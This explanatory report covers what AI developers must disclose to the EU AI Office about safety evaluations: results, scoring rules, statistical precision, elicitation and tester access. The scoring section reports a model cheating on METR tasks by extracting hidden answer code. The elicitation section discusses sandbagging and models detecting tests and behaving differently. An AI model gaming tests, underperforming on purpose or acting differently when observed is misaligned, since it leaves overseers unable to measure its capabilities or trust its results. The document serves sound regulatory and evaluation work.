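# What AI developers must report to the EU AI Office about their safety evaluations

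## What is a Safety and Security Model Report, and who reads it?

A Safety and Security Model Report is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model explains to the European Commission how it tested the model for large-scale dangers and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Its reader is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Developers must submit the report because they have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook published in July 2025 for complying with the Act. The Code calls the document a "Model Report" and a developer that has signed a "signatory."

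### The models and the duties

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have extra duties for a smaller group of these models, those with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect may come from the models' reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that use it.

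The law firm Steptoe explains that a model can enter the group in two ways. The first is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, used to measure computing effort). The second is for the Commission to designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

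Article 55(1), in the text given by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, puts four duties on the developers of these models:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
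- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Of these duties, only incident reporting requires a developer to send the AI Office anything without being asked. Article 53(1)(a) also requires technical documentation that includes evaluation results, but the developer provides it on request, as the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. The Code adds the idea that developers should send a full account of their evaluations around the time of release, without waiting for a request.

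### The Code's legal standing

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues turned the duties of Article 55(1) into ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and put much of the technical detail in appendices. Commitment 7 creates the Model Report, Commitment 3 and Appendix 3 cover evaluation, Commitment 6 covers cybersecurity, and Commitment 9 covers incidents.

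The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so developers do not have to sign it. The Commission and the AI Board of member-state representatives have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. However, Samwald and colleagues wrote in Objective A of the chapter that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

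Article 55(2) allows developers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Under the same article, only harmonised standards give developers a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators will assume a developer who follows the standard complies with the Act, as far as the standard covers the duties in question. Article 56 lets the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the Union, but it attaches no presumption either. Many summaries overstate what signatories gain. For example, CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity".

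The AI Office does not have to presume that signatories comply with Article 55. Its staff can read a signatory's Model Report, find the evaluations inadequate and conclude that the developer has not met the article's requirements.

Signing does change how the European Commission supervises a developer. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission commits to focusing enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code and says that they benefit from "increased trust". A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. According to CSET, Meta took this course in July 2025, when it announced that it would not sign.

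### Enforcement and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 101 sets this limit. The 7% figure in some press reports is the Article 99 limit for prohibited AI practices. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to the Portuguese trade agency Portugal Global, which cites the Commission's announcement.

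The Code is voluntary, so a developer would be fined only for breaching the Act. A thin Model Report is not itself an offence, but it leaves the developer with weak evidence that it met Article 55. It is still unclear how strictly the AI Office will read the reports. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers, which suggests that they will face questions well before fines.

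### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must also submit Model Reports, but it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The list was originally longer, with some 26 companies reported in Euronews on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). The Commission gives no reason for the difference, though it warns that new signatures may take time to appear.

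The number of firms listed is a poor guide to the number of Model Reports. The Commission says the chapter concerns only the small number of developers with the most advanced models, and many of the listed firms probably have no such model.

### Where evaluations fit in the risk process

The Model Report documents a process that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the market. It starts with identifying risks. Each signatory searches for systemic risks of its own model, but four are on everyone's list, because Samwald and colleagues specified them in Appendix 1.4:

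- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, where a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

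For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how harm might come about, and then analyses the risk. This analysis includes model evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do or can affect. Examples in Measure 3.2 include question-and-answer sets, red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help than without it.

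The Code's rules on evaluation also repeatedly use the terms "trajectory" and "elicitation". Suppose testers give a model access to a computer with a known security flaw and ask it to break in. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every command, every reply from the computer and any reasoning the model wrote down. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out everything the model can do in such a test, for example with better prompts, more tools, more computing time or additional training. Without it, it is hard to tell whether a model that fails to break in lacks the skill or was set up badly by the testers.

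The signatory combines the test results with information from outside the model, such as incident data and expert interviews. It then models how harm could occur and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It decides whether the risk is acceptable using criteria from its own Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that covers all its models. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability or risk. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for error and later change. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the steps before it proceeds.

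The Appendix 3 standards on rigour and elicitation apply to the evaluations in this full process. Signatories also run lighter tests, many of them automated, at intervals over a model's life. Under Measure 1.2, these tests need not meet the same standards.

### What the report contains and when it is due

Commitment 7 divides the content of the Model Report among five measures.

| Measure | What the signatory provides |
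|---|---|
| 7.1 Model description and behaviour | A high-level account of the model and its development, its expected uses, the versions on the market, and a specification of how it should behave, with the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything) |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and how the decision to go ahead came about |
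| 7.3 Risk identification, analysis and mitigation | Evaluation results and methods, sample outputs, risk estimates, safety and security measures, and plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 External reports | Available reports from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having used no external evaluator |
| 7.5 Changes to the risk landscape | Information on whether the model alters the wider picture of risk, for example through a new and much more efficient architecture |

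The AI Office learns about evaluations mostly through Measure 7.3. Small and mid-sized signatories may give less detail throughout.

The report is due by the time the signatory places the model on the market. The signatory can have up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report, which need contain only the information under Measures 7.2 and 7.5. For about three weeks while the public is already using the model, the AI Office may therefore have the developer's argument for releasing it but not the test evidence behind that argument. Signatories must update the report if something materially undermines their justification. With some exceptions, they must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

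### Three layers of record

The Model Report is the fullest account that the AI Office receives without having to request it. Under Measure 7.7, the Office receives the report without redactions, except for any that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary. The signatory also keeps a file with a "detailed description" of the evaluations, which only the AI Office can request under Measure 10.1.

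Under Measure 10.2 of the Code of Practice, signatories must publish even a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They need not publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed, which roughly means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and creates no materially different route to harm. A published summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but it need not include test methods or sample outputs. Signatories remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised these limits because they leave the public with little information to scrutinise developers' practices. A full account of how a model helped with a weapons task could help an attacker, which is a reason for some secrecy, but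 not for withholding basic facts such as how many times the testers ran each task.

Officials who read the report also have a duty of confidentiality. Article 55(3) applies the confidentiality obligations of Article 78 to everything the authorities obtain under Article 55, including trade secrets, and recital (d) of the chapter extends the same treatment to whatever signatories send the AI Office under the Code. These obligations do not stop a developer from publishing its own report, and Measure 7.7 mentions a publicly accessible link as one way to deliver it.

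As of early October 2026, no signatory appeared to have taken up that option and published a complete Model Report, although one could have gone online without attracting much notice. Outside readers can therefore look up the Code's requirements but cannot check what any report contains. The closest public evidence is system cards, which many developers publish alongside a new model to describe its tests and behaviour, and anything the external evaluators publish, since they keep control of their own findings under Measure 7.4. Developers write system cards for a general audience and need not follow Measure 7.3 in them. A card may omit details that the AI Office received, such as the number of test runs, and a detailed card does not prove that the confidential report is equally thorough.

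## What must the report say about the tests, the scoring and the results?

Most of what a signatory must tell the AI Office about its evaluations comes under Measure 7.3(1)(e). In the text that the European Commission published, this point requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", together with descriptions of:

- (i) how the signatory conducted the evaluations;
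- (ii) the tests and tasks in them;
- (iii) how it scored them;
- (iv) how it elicited the model;
- (v) how the scores compare with human baselines "where applicable", across versions of the model and across evaluation settings.

The Code provides a form for developers to fill in for its transparency chapter but not for its safety and security chapter, so each signatory decides how to turn these short phrases into a document.

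### Which results count

The requirement to report "all results" covers only results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and the signatory is the first to judge relevance. Suppose a developer runs a set of biology questions on three successive versions of a model, with two different prompts, and gets six scores. All six seem relevant, because the spread between them shows how far to trust any one of them. A developer could still argue that the early versions no longer matter and report only the last score. The glossary doesn't define "result", which could mean one percentage for a whole test or a table of every attempt.

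Two features of the text support fuller reporting. First, Measure 7.3(1) requires "any information relevant to understanding" the results, and the glossary defines a list that follows the word "including" as a minimum. AI Office staff could therefore argue that a signatory must report, for example, the number of attempts behind a percentage, although the list doesn't mention it. Second, the measure isn't limited to evaluations that meet the Appendix 3 standards. If one of the lighter tests that signatories run at intervals reveals something important about a systemic risk, its results seem to belong in the Model Report too.

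### The tests and tasks

Measure 3.2 describes in general terms the evaluations a signatory must run. They must be at least state of the art, suit the model and the risk, and cover the relevant kinds of input and output, such as text or images. Signatories may choose from the measure's eight example methods or use others, but they must include open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities.

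Readers need different information for different kinds of test. The Code does not break this down by kind, so the right-hand column below is based on how each kind of test works.

| Kind of test | What the result shows | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets and benchmarks | The share of answers marked correct | How many questions there were, how hard they were, and whether the model could have seen them in training |
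| Agent tasks, where the model acts through tools | How often the model reached a goal, or how far it got | The tools and environment, the number of tasks and attempts, the limits on time or computing, and what counted as success |
| Red-teaming | Whether testers could make the model misbehave | The testers' skill and hours, the safeguards in place, and the attacks that failed as well as those that worked |
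| Human uplift studies | How much better people did with the model than without it | The number and background of the participants, and what help the comparison group had |
| Open-ended testing | Findings, often without a score | What the testers looked for, how long they spent, and where they found nothing |

The other examples in Measure 3.2 are more specialised and include model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it, and proxy evaluations, which use unclassified stand-ins for classified material.

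A Model Report needs to describe its methods as well as name them, because terms in this field are not uniform. *Best Practice*, guidance on automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "open-ended evaluation" for a test whose questions have many acceptable answers, which graders often mark against a rubric. The Network has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the United States. In the Code, open-ended testing is exploratory work. If a Model Report mentions "open-ended evaluations" without explanation, the term could mean either.

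A benchmark's name is also a weak guide to what it measures. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue that AI evaluation depends heavily on established benchmarks that were not designed to measure the systemic risks in the Code. To measure the gap, they used an AI model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and propensities that matter under EU rules. The International Network advises evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure and explain why the chosen tasks measure it. A high score on a virology exam, for instance, shows knowledge of virology. A signatory that claims the score also shows the model could help someone produce a pathogen should give its reasons.

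### Scoring

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways to score a model's output. Testers can compare it with a reference answer, calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, ask another AI model to judge it, or run it as code and see whether it works. The choice affects the result, so the same model can score differently on the same multiple-choice questions depending on whether testers read its probabilities or its written answers.

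An AI judge can also introduce errors by scoring answers wrongly. The International Network recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and testing the judge for bias. A signatory that wrote only "a language model graded the answers" would arguably have described how it scored the evaluation, but the reader would not know how often the judge made mistakes or whether it tended to mark dangerous answers as harmless.

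For agent tasks, testers must also decide what to do when a model reaches the goal by cheating. In June 2026 this decision changed one published result by a factor of more than 20. METR, a research non-profit, was estimating the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as trying to improve the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding, and calculated the time horizon in three ways.

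| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based that judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

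A confidence interval covers chance variation under one scoring rule but not the choice of rule. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would not know that another defensible rule gives 71 hours. Point (iii) would require a signatory in METR's position to disclose that it counted cheating as failure. The point does not clearly require the signatory to report how many attempts the rule affected or to recalculate the score under a different rule, although "all results" would arguably cover any alternative figures it had already calculated. The wording of the instructions also matters because METR believes that prompts and task descriptions can influence how often a model cheats.

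### Comparisons with people, versions and settings

A model's score of 60% on a set of laboratory questions means something different if experts score 30% than if they score 90%. The Code requires signatories to compare scores with human baselines only "where applicable", and does not define when that is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assesses developers' published reports on chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a set of reporting criteria under which developers should provide an informative comparison point, such as the performance of human experts. It uses Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro as one example of how more information about expert baselines could help readers interpret a score.

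*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods for measuring human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support comparisons with AI, and it offers a reporting checklist. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the paper, was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, but the Code contains no such checklist. A signatory could write that its model "outperformed experts" without saying how many experts there were, what their field was or how much time they had.

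The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a fuller account. In its main set of cyber tasks, the baseline is the time a human expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It also reports that AISI had only a few timings for the six longest tasks, those of eight hours or more, so readers can see that the comparison is weakest on the tasks that most influence the results for the strongest models.

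Signatories must also compare scores across model versions. In the glossary, "model" generally covers the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. Comparing versions with and without safeguards is especially useful. If both fail a task, the model probably lacks the skill, at least under the conditions of the test. If only the version with safeguards fails, the low score is due to refusals, which an attacker might find a way around.

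Point (v) requires signatories to compare results across settings, but it doesn't specify which settings they must try. The comparison shows how far a score depends on the conditions of the test. AISI caps its main cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). It acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but keeps it so that scores stay comparable over time. With the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. A report that gave only the capped score would therefore understate what the model can do with more computing.

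### The duty of rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires signatories to conduct their evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means the evaluations must be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is internally valid if its results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. It is externally valid if its results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if others can obtain consistent results.

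The glossary gives examples of how a signatory might demonstrate internal validity. They include:

- using large enough samples, and measuring statistical significance and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size);
- preventing contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training, for instance by respecting "canary strings", which are unique markers that allow developers to filter test material out of training data;
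- running the evaluation several times under different conditions;
- inspecting trajectories in detail;
- guarding against bias in human marking, by hiding information that could sway the annotators or by reporting how often they agree.

The glossary lists these items as ways in which validity "may be shown", and adds that the right demonstration will differ between risks and methods. Some flexibility makes sense, since a power calculation that suits a thousand exam questions would be of little use when five experts probe a model for a week. As a result, however, none of these items is a required field of the Model Report, and a signatory that never calculates statistical power can claim internal validity on other grounds. Appendix 3.1 governs how signatories run their evaluations, but Measure 7.3(1)(e) does not separately require them to prove that the evaluations were valid. The AI Office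 can ask for more under Measure 10.1, including the signatory's reasons for choosing a particular state-of-the-art method.

The International Network describes the duty slightly more strictly. A footnote in its guidance says Appendix 3 requires evaluations "to demonstrate" the three qualities, whereas signatories commit to "ensuring" them. The EU belongs to the network, so the footnote may hint at how officials read the duty, but the guidance does not bind signatories. The AI Office also has no settled professional standard to rely on. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency opened for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

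### A fictional example: 40 cyber tasks

A fictional example shows the problem with leaving out such details. Suppose a developer tests its model on 40 cyber tasks, with 10 attempts at each, and the model succeeds in 120 of the 400 attempts. The developer's Model Report gives the score as 30%, and the reader wants to know how precise that is.

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move the score. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. For results that are either a success or a failure, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent observations. If all 400 attempts are independent, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or about 2.3 percentage points.

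Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, because a model can solve some tasks and not others. In the extreme case, the model always solves 12 of the tasks and never the other 28. The score is still 30%, but the nine attempts after the first at each task add no information. The developer effectively has 40 observations, so the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/40), or about 7.2 points.

Most real tests fall somewhere in between. With K attempts at each of n tasks, Miller's approach gives

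standard error = √((B + W/K)/n)

where B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts reduce only the part of the error that comes from W. To reduce the part that comes from B, the developer needs more tasks.

| How the model performs on the 40 tasks | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| It has a 30% chance of solving each task | 2.3 points | 25.5% to 34.5% |
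| It has a 60% chance on 20 tasks and no chance on the other 20 | 5.0 points | 20.1% to 39.9% |
| It always solves 12 tasks and never solves the other 28 | 7.2 points | 15.8% to 44.2% |

If the developer had set the threshold for its next systemic risk tier at 35%, the model would appear safely below it only if every task were equally hard. With either of the other patterns, the true score could be above the threshold.

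The pattern also affects the risk. A model with a 30% chance on every task would solve any given task at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time, so an attacker who can keep trying would nearly always succeed. A model that always solves the same 12 tasks gains nothing from further tries. The model whose score has the smallest standard error would therefore be more useful to a patient attacker.

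It also matters what the error bar measures. NIST distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. If the model always solves the same 12 tasks, repeating the test will give exactly 30% again. The 7.2 points describe how much the score might change with a different set of 40 tasks of the same kind. For systemic risk, accuracy across the larger population is usually the relevant figure, because attackers will not limit themselves to the developer's tasks.

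Published data suggest that uneven patterns are common. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the baseline agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. For one session of 512 attempts, the formula for independent attempts gives a standard error of 1.75 points. The study estimated a smaller variation, about 1.0 point, for repeats of the same tasks. Miller's formula, applied to the same data, gives roughly 3 points for a new set of similar tasks. A developer could quote any of these three figures as "the standard error", and a reader could not tell which one it was.

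Similarly, *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) covers 15 tasks with five attempts at each, and reports that intervals calculated over attempts are typically about 1.5 times too narrow. Tasks can also be related, for example when several use the same simulated network. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, in which many questions concern the same passage.

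To tell which row of the table applies, a reader of the fictional Model Report would need:

- the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each;
- the number of successes on each task, which here means 40 numbers;
- any groups of related tasks;
- if the developer gives an error bar, how it calculated it and whether it refers to the same tasks or to similar ones.

All of this would fit on half a page. The number of tasks and attempts arguably falls under points (i) and (ii), which cover how the signatory conducted the evaluations and what tasks they contained. The signatory must report the number of successes on each task only if "all results" means more than the overall score.

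### Ten runs on one simulated network

Some of the most realistic tests consist of a single long task, so the number of attempts is the main limit on their precision. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

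The observed success rate doubled, but with only 10 attempts per version, the uncertainty is very large. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives widely overlapping 95% ranges of about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. If the two versions were equally able, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time, by Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of counts.

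AISI had other reasons to consider the newer version stronger. For example, it completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. The comparison across versions in point (v) needs counts as well as percentages, because "30%, then 60%" could come from 10 attempts or from 1,000, and only the larger test would be enough by itself to show that the newer version is stronger.

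The scoring rule also matters. The earlier version completed the whole attack in 30% of its attempts, but on average it got through 22 of the 32 steps. The 30% rate measures how often the model could take over this network alone. The average number of steps shows how far it might take an attacker who could help when it got stuck. A signatory that reported only complete attacks would leave out evidence about the danger of such assisted attacks.

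The Wilson intervals cover only further attempts on this one network, so they can't show how the model would do on others. AISI says its simulations differ from real networks because they have no active defenders, lack common defensive tools, and don't penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

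Describing how the test differed from the real world is one of the glossary's examples of how to show external validity, so it is optional in a Model Report. But Measure 7.6 includes developments that materially undermine the external validity of evaluations among the grounds for updating the report. Without that description, AI Office staff would find it hard to tell when this had happened.

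## What must it say about how the model was elicited and what access the testers had?

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Point (e)(iv) of Measure 7.3(1), in the chapter that the European Commission publishes, therefore requires a description of how the signatory elicited the model, and point (g) requires one of the access and resources the testers had. The two are linked because testers can use only the elicitation methods that their access allows.

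### The standard for elicitation

Point (e)(iv) refers to Appendix 3.2, which sets the standard for model elicitation. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for instance by sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues defined "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as best at the time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. On paper, then, a signatory that does only what its competitors do would fall short.

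The standard applies to a model's tendencies as well as its skills. To test whether a model tends to deceive people, for example, testers would need to put it in situations where deception helps it reach a goal, not just ask it whether it would deceive anyone.

Appendix 3.2 also sets two minimum conditions. Testers must at least match the elicitation ability of the "misuse actors" in the signatory's risk scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal group that could write its own scaffolding and let the model work on a target for days, the testers must be able to do the same. If the group could download the model and retrain it to stop refusing, the testers need to try that too. Testers must also match the way people are likely to use the model, including its tools and scaffolding, so a chat window would be a poor place to test a model that will run commands on customers' computers. The signatory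 has to consider products it is planning. It also has to consider known products built on similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model.

The strictness of the condition on misuse actors depends on the scenario, which the signatory writes. For model theft, the Code's glossary describes outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million to spend, but Appendix 3.2 has no such profile for people who misuse a model. A signatory whose scenario involves a lone amateur therefore has a lower minimum to meet than one whose scenario involves a well-funded team. The general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques still applies to both, but AI Office staff can't judge the elicitation without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind.

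### How much the setup can change a score

Suppose a developer tests its model on a set of long cyber tasks. With simple scaffolding, which drops the early steps of a task from the model's context, the model solves 50% of them. With scaffolding that lets it keep notes on what it has already tried, the same model solves 80%. If the developer had set the threshold for its next systemic risk tier at 70%, it would find that the model had reached that tier only if it tested with the second scaffolding.

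Such gaps also appear in real safety tests. For example, GPT-5.5 solved a long cyber task on every attempt only when it ran without AISI's cap on tokens.

To find out how dangerous a model is, testers want the best setup they can find for that model, and Appendix 3.2 requires such a setup. Testers can also have a good reason to use a setup that gives a lower score, because testing models under identical conditions allows fair comparisons. UK AISI describes international guidance for outside evaluators that covers both how to keep settings comparable and how to improve elicitation over repeated rounds. A Model Report that gave results only from a standard setup could fall short of the appendix, even if it supported careful comparisons.

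The number of attempts also matters. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight developers' disclosures with Appendix 3.2 in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Four of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) belong to companies that signed the chapter. The practices the institute recorded include flexible token limits in cyber tests and "pass@5" results in CBRN tests. A pass@5 score is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts.

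If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with p at 20% could therefore appear in a Model Report with a success rate of 20%, 67% or 89%, depending on whether the developer allows one, five or ten attempts.

The figure that best reflects the risk depends on how easily an attacker can recognise a success. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer sees at once whether it worked, and can try again if it didn't. But someone following a model's laboratory instructions might need weeks of work to discover a mistake, so the success rate on a single attempt is more informative in that case. A signatory that reports pass@5 should explain why five attempts are realistic for the attacker in its scenario.

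### What a usable description contains

Appendix 3.2 introduces several elicitation methods with "such as", so they are examples. The table lists what a reader would need to judge the elicitation, and whether the Code mentions each item.

| What to describe | Why it affects the result | Status in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | A model that refuses a task may still have the skill | Not in Appendix 3.2, though signatories must compare scores across versions |
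| Prompts | A clearer instruction or a worked example can raise the score | Example in Appendix 3.2 |
| Tools and scaffolding | Without the right tools, a model may fail tasks that it could otherwise do | Example in Appendix 3.2, and an example of how to match expected use |
| Token and time budgets | A model may run out of budget before it finishes | Examples in Appendix 3.2, as "test-time compute" and "rate limits" |
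| Number of attempts, and how testers chose among them | More attempts mean more chances of a success | Not named |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training can remove refusals or sharpen a skill | Example in Appendix 3.2 |
| Checks for refusals and software bugs | Either can make a capable model look weak | Appendix 3.4, as a purpose of the engineering budget |
| Checks for sandbagging | The model may be holding back | Minimising the risk is a duty, but the Code names no specific check in Appendix 3.2 |

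A signatory needs to give these details for each test, because the setup usually differs between tests. Testers might fine-tune a model for biology questions but not for cyber tasks, and a single description of elicitation for all tests would hide that difference. UK AISI sets out a consensus among government institutes that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation they carried out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators also explain why their choices suit the purpose of the test, though neither document binds signatories.

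A list of methods doesn't show whether more work would have raised the score. Suppose two developers each improve their elicitation over four rounds, and both end with a score of 39%. The first developer's scores were 20%, 34%, 38% and 39%, while the second's were 20%, 26%, 33% and 39%. The first model seems close to its limit with the methods tried, but the second was still gaining about six points per round when the testers stopped, so a fifth round might well have pushed it past 40%. If both developers had set the threshold for their next systemic risk tier at 40%, the second would need a much larger safety margin. Measure 4.1 names under-elicitation as one of the uncertainties that the margin must take into account.

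A signatory could give this history in one line per test. Point (e)(iv) does not specifically require it, although earlier scores may count among the "results" that signatories must report.

### Refusals, sandbagging and test awareness

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, so testers often test a "helpful-only" version with little or no such training. Its scores are a better guide to what an attacker could get the model to do after bypassing the safeguards. A Model Report therefore needs to state which version produced each score.

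Sandbagging is harder to detect because the model appears to be trying. The glossary's definition of "deception" includes cases where a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does worse. Researchers call the ability to detect a test "evaluation awareness", and Appendix 1.3.1 lists it among the capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk. Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of behaviour, since a model may act more carefully when it detects a test. If it does, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

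Testers can look for sandbagging in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this can help to separate refusals and apparent underperformance from the real limits of a model's ability. The method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Measure 7.5 gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of a change that signatories should report to the AI Office. Testers can also fine-tune the model on correct solutions. If its score jumps after very little training, it may already have had the skill.

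None of these checks can prove that a model is not sandbagging, so the value of a statement such as "we found no evidence of sandbagging" depends on how the testers looked for it. AI Office staff would want to know how many trajectories the testers read, how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether its scores changed when the testers made the setting more realistic.

### The access and resources testers need

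Measure 7.3(1)(g) covers the signatory's own evaluation teams and any independent external evaluators. For external evaluators, the signatory can either write the description itself or arrange for them to send it directly to the AI Office when the signatory submits the Model Report. If the evaluators send it directly, the AI Office gets an account of their access that the developer didn't write.

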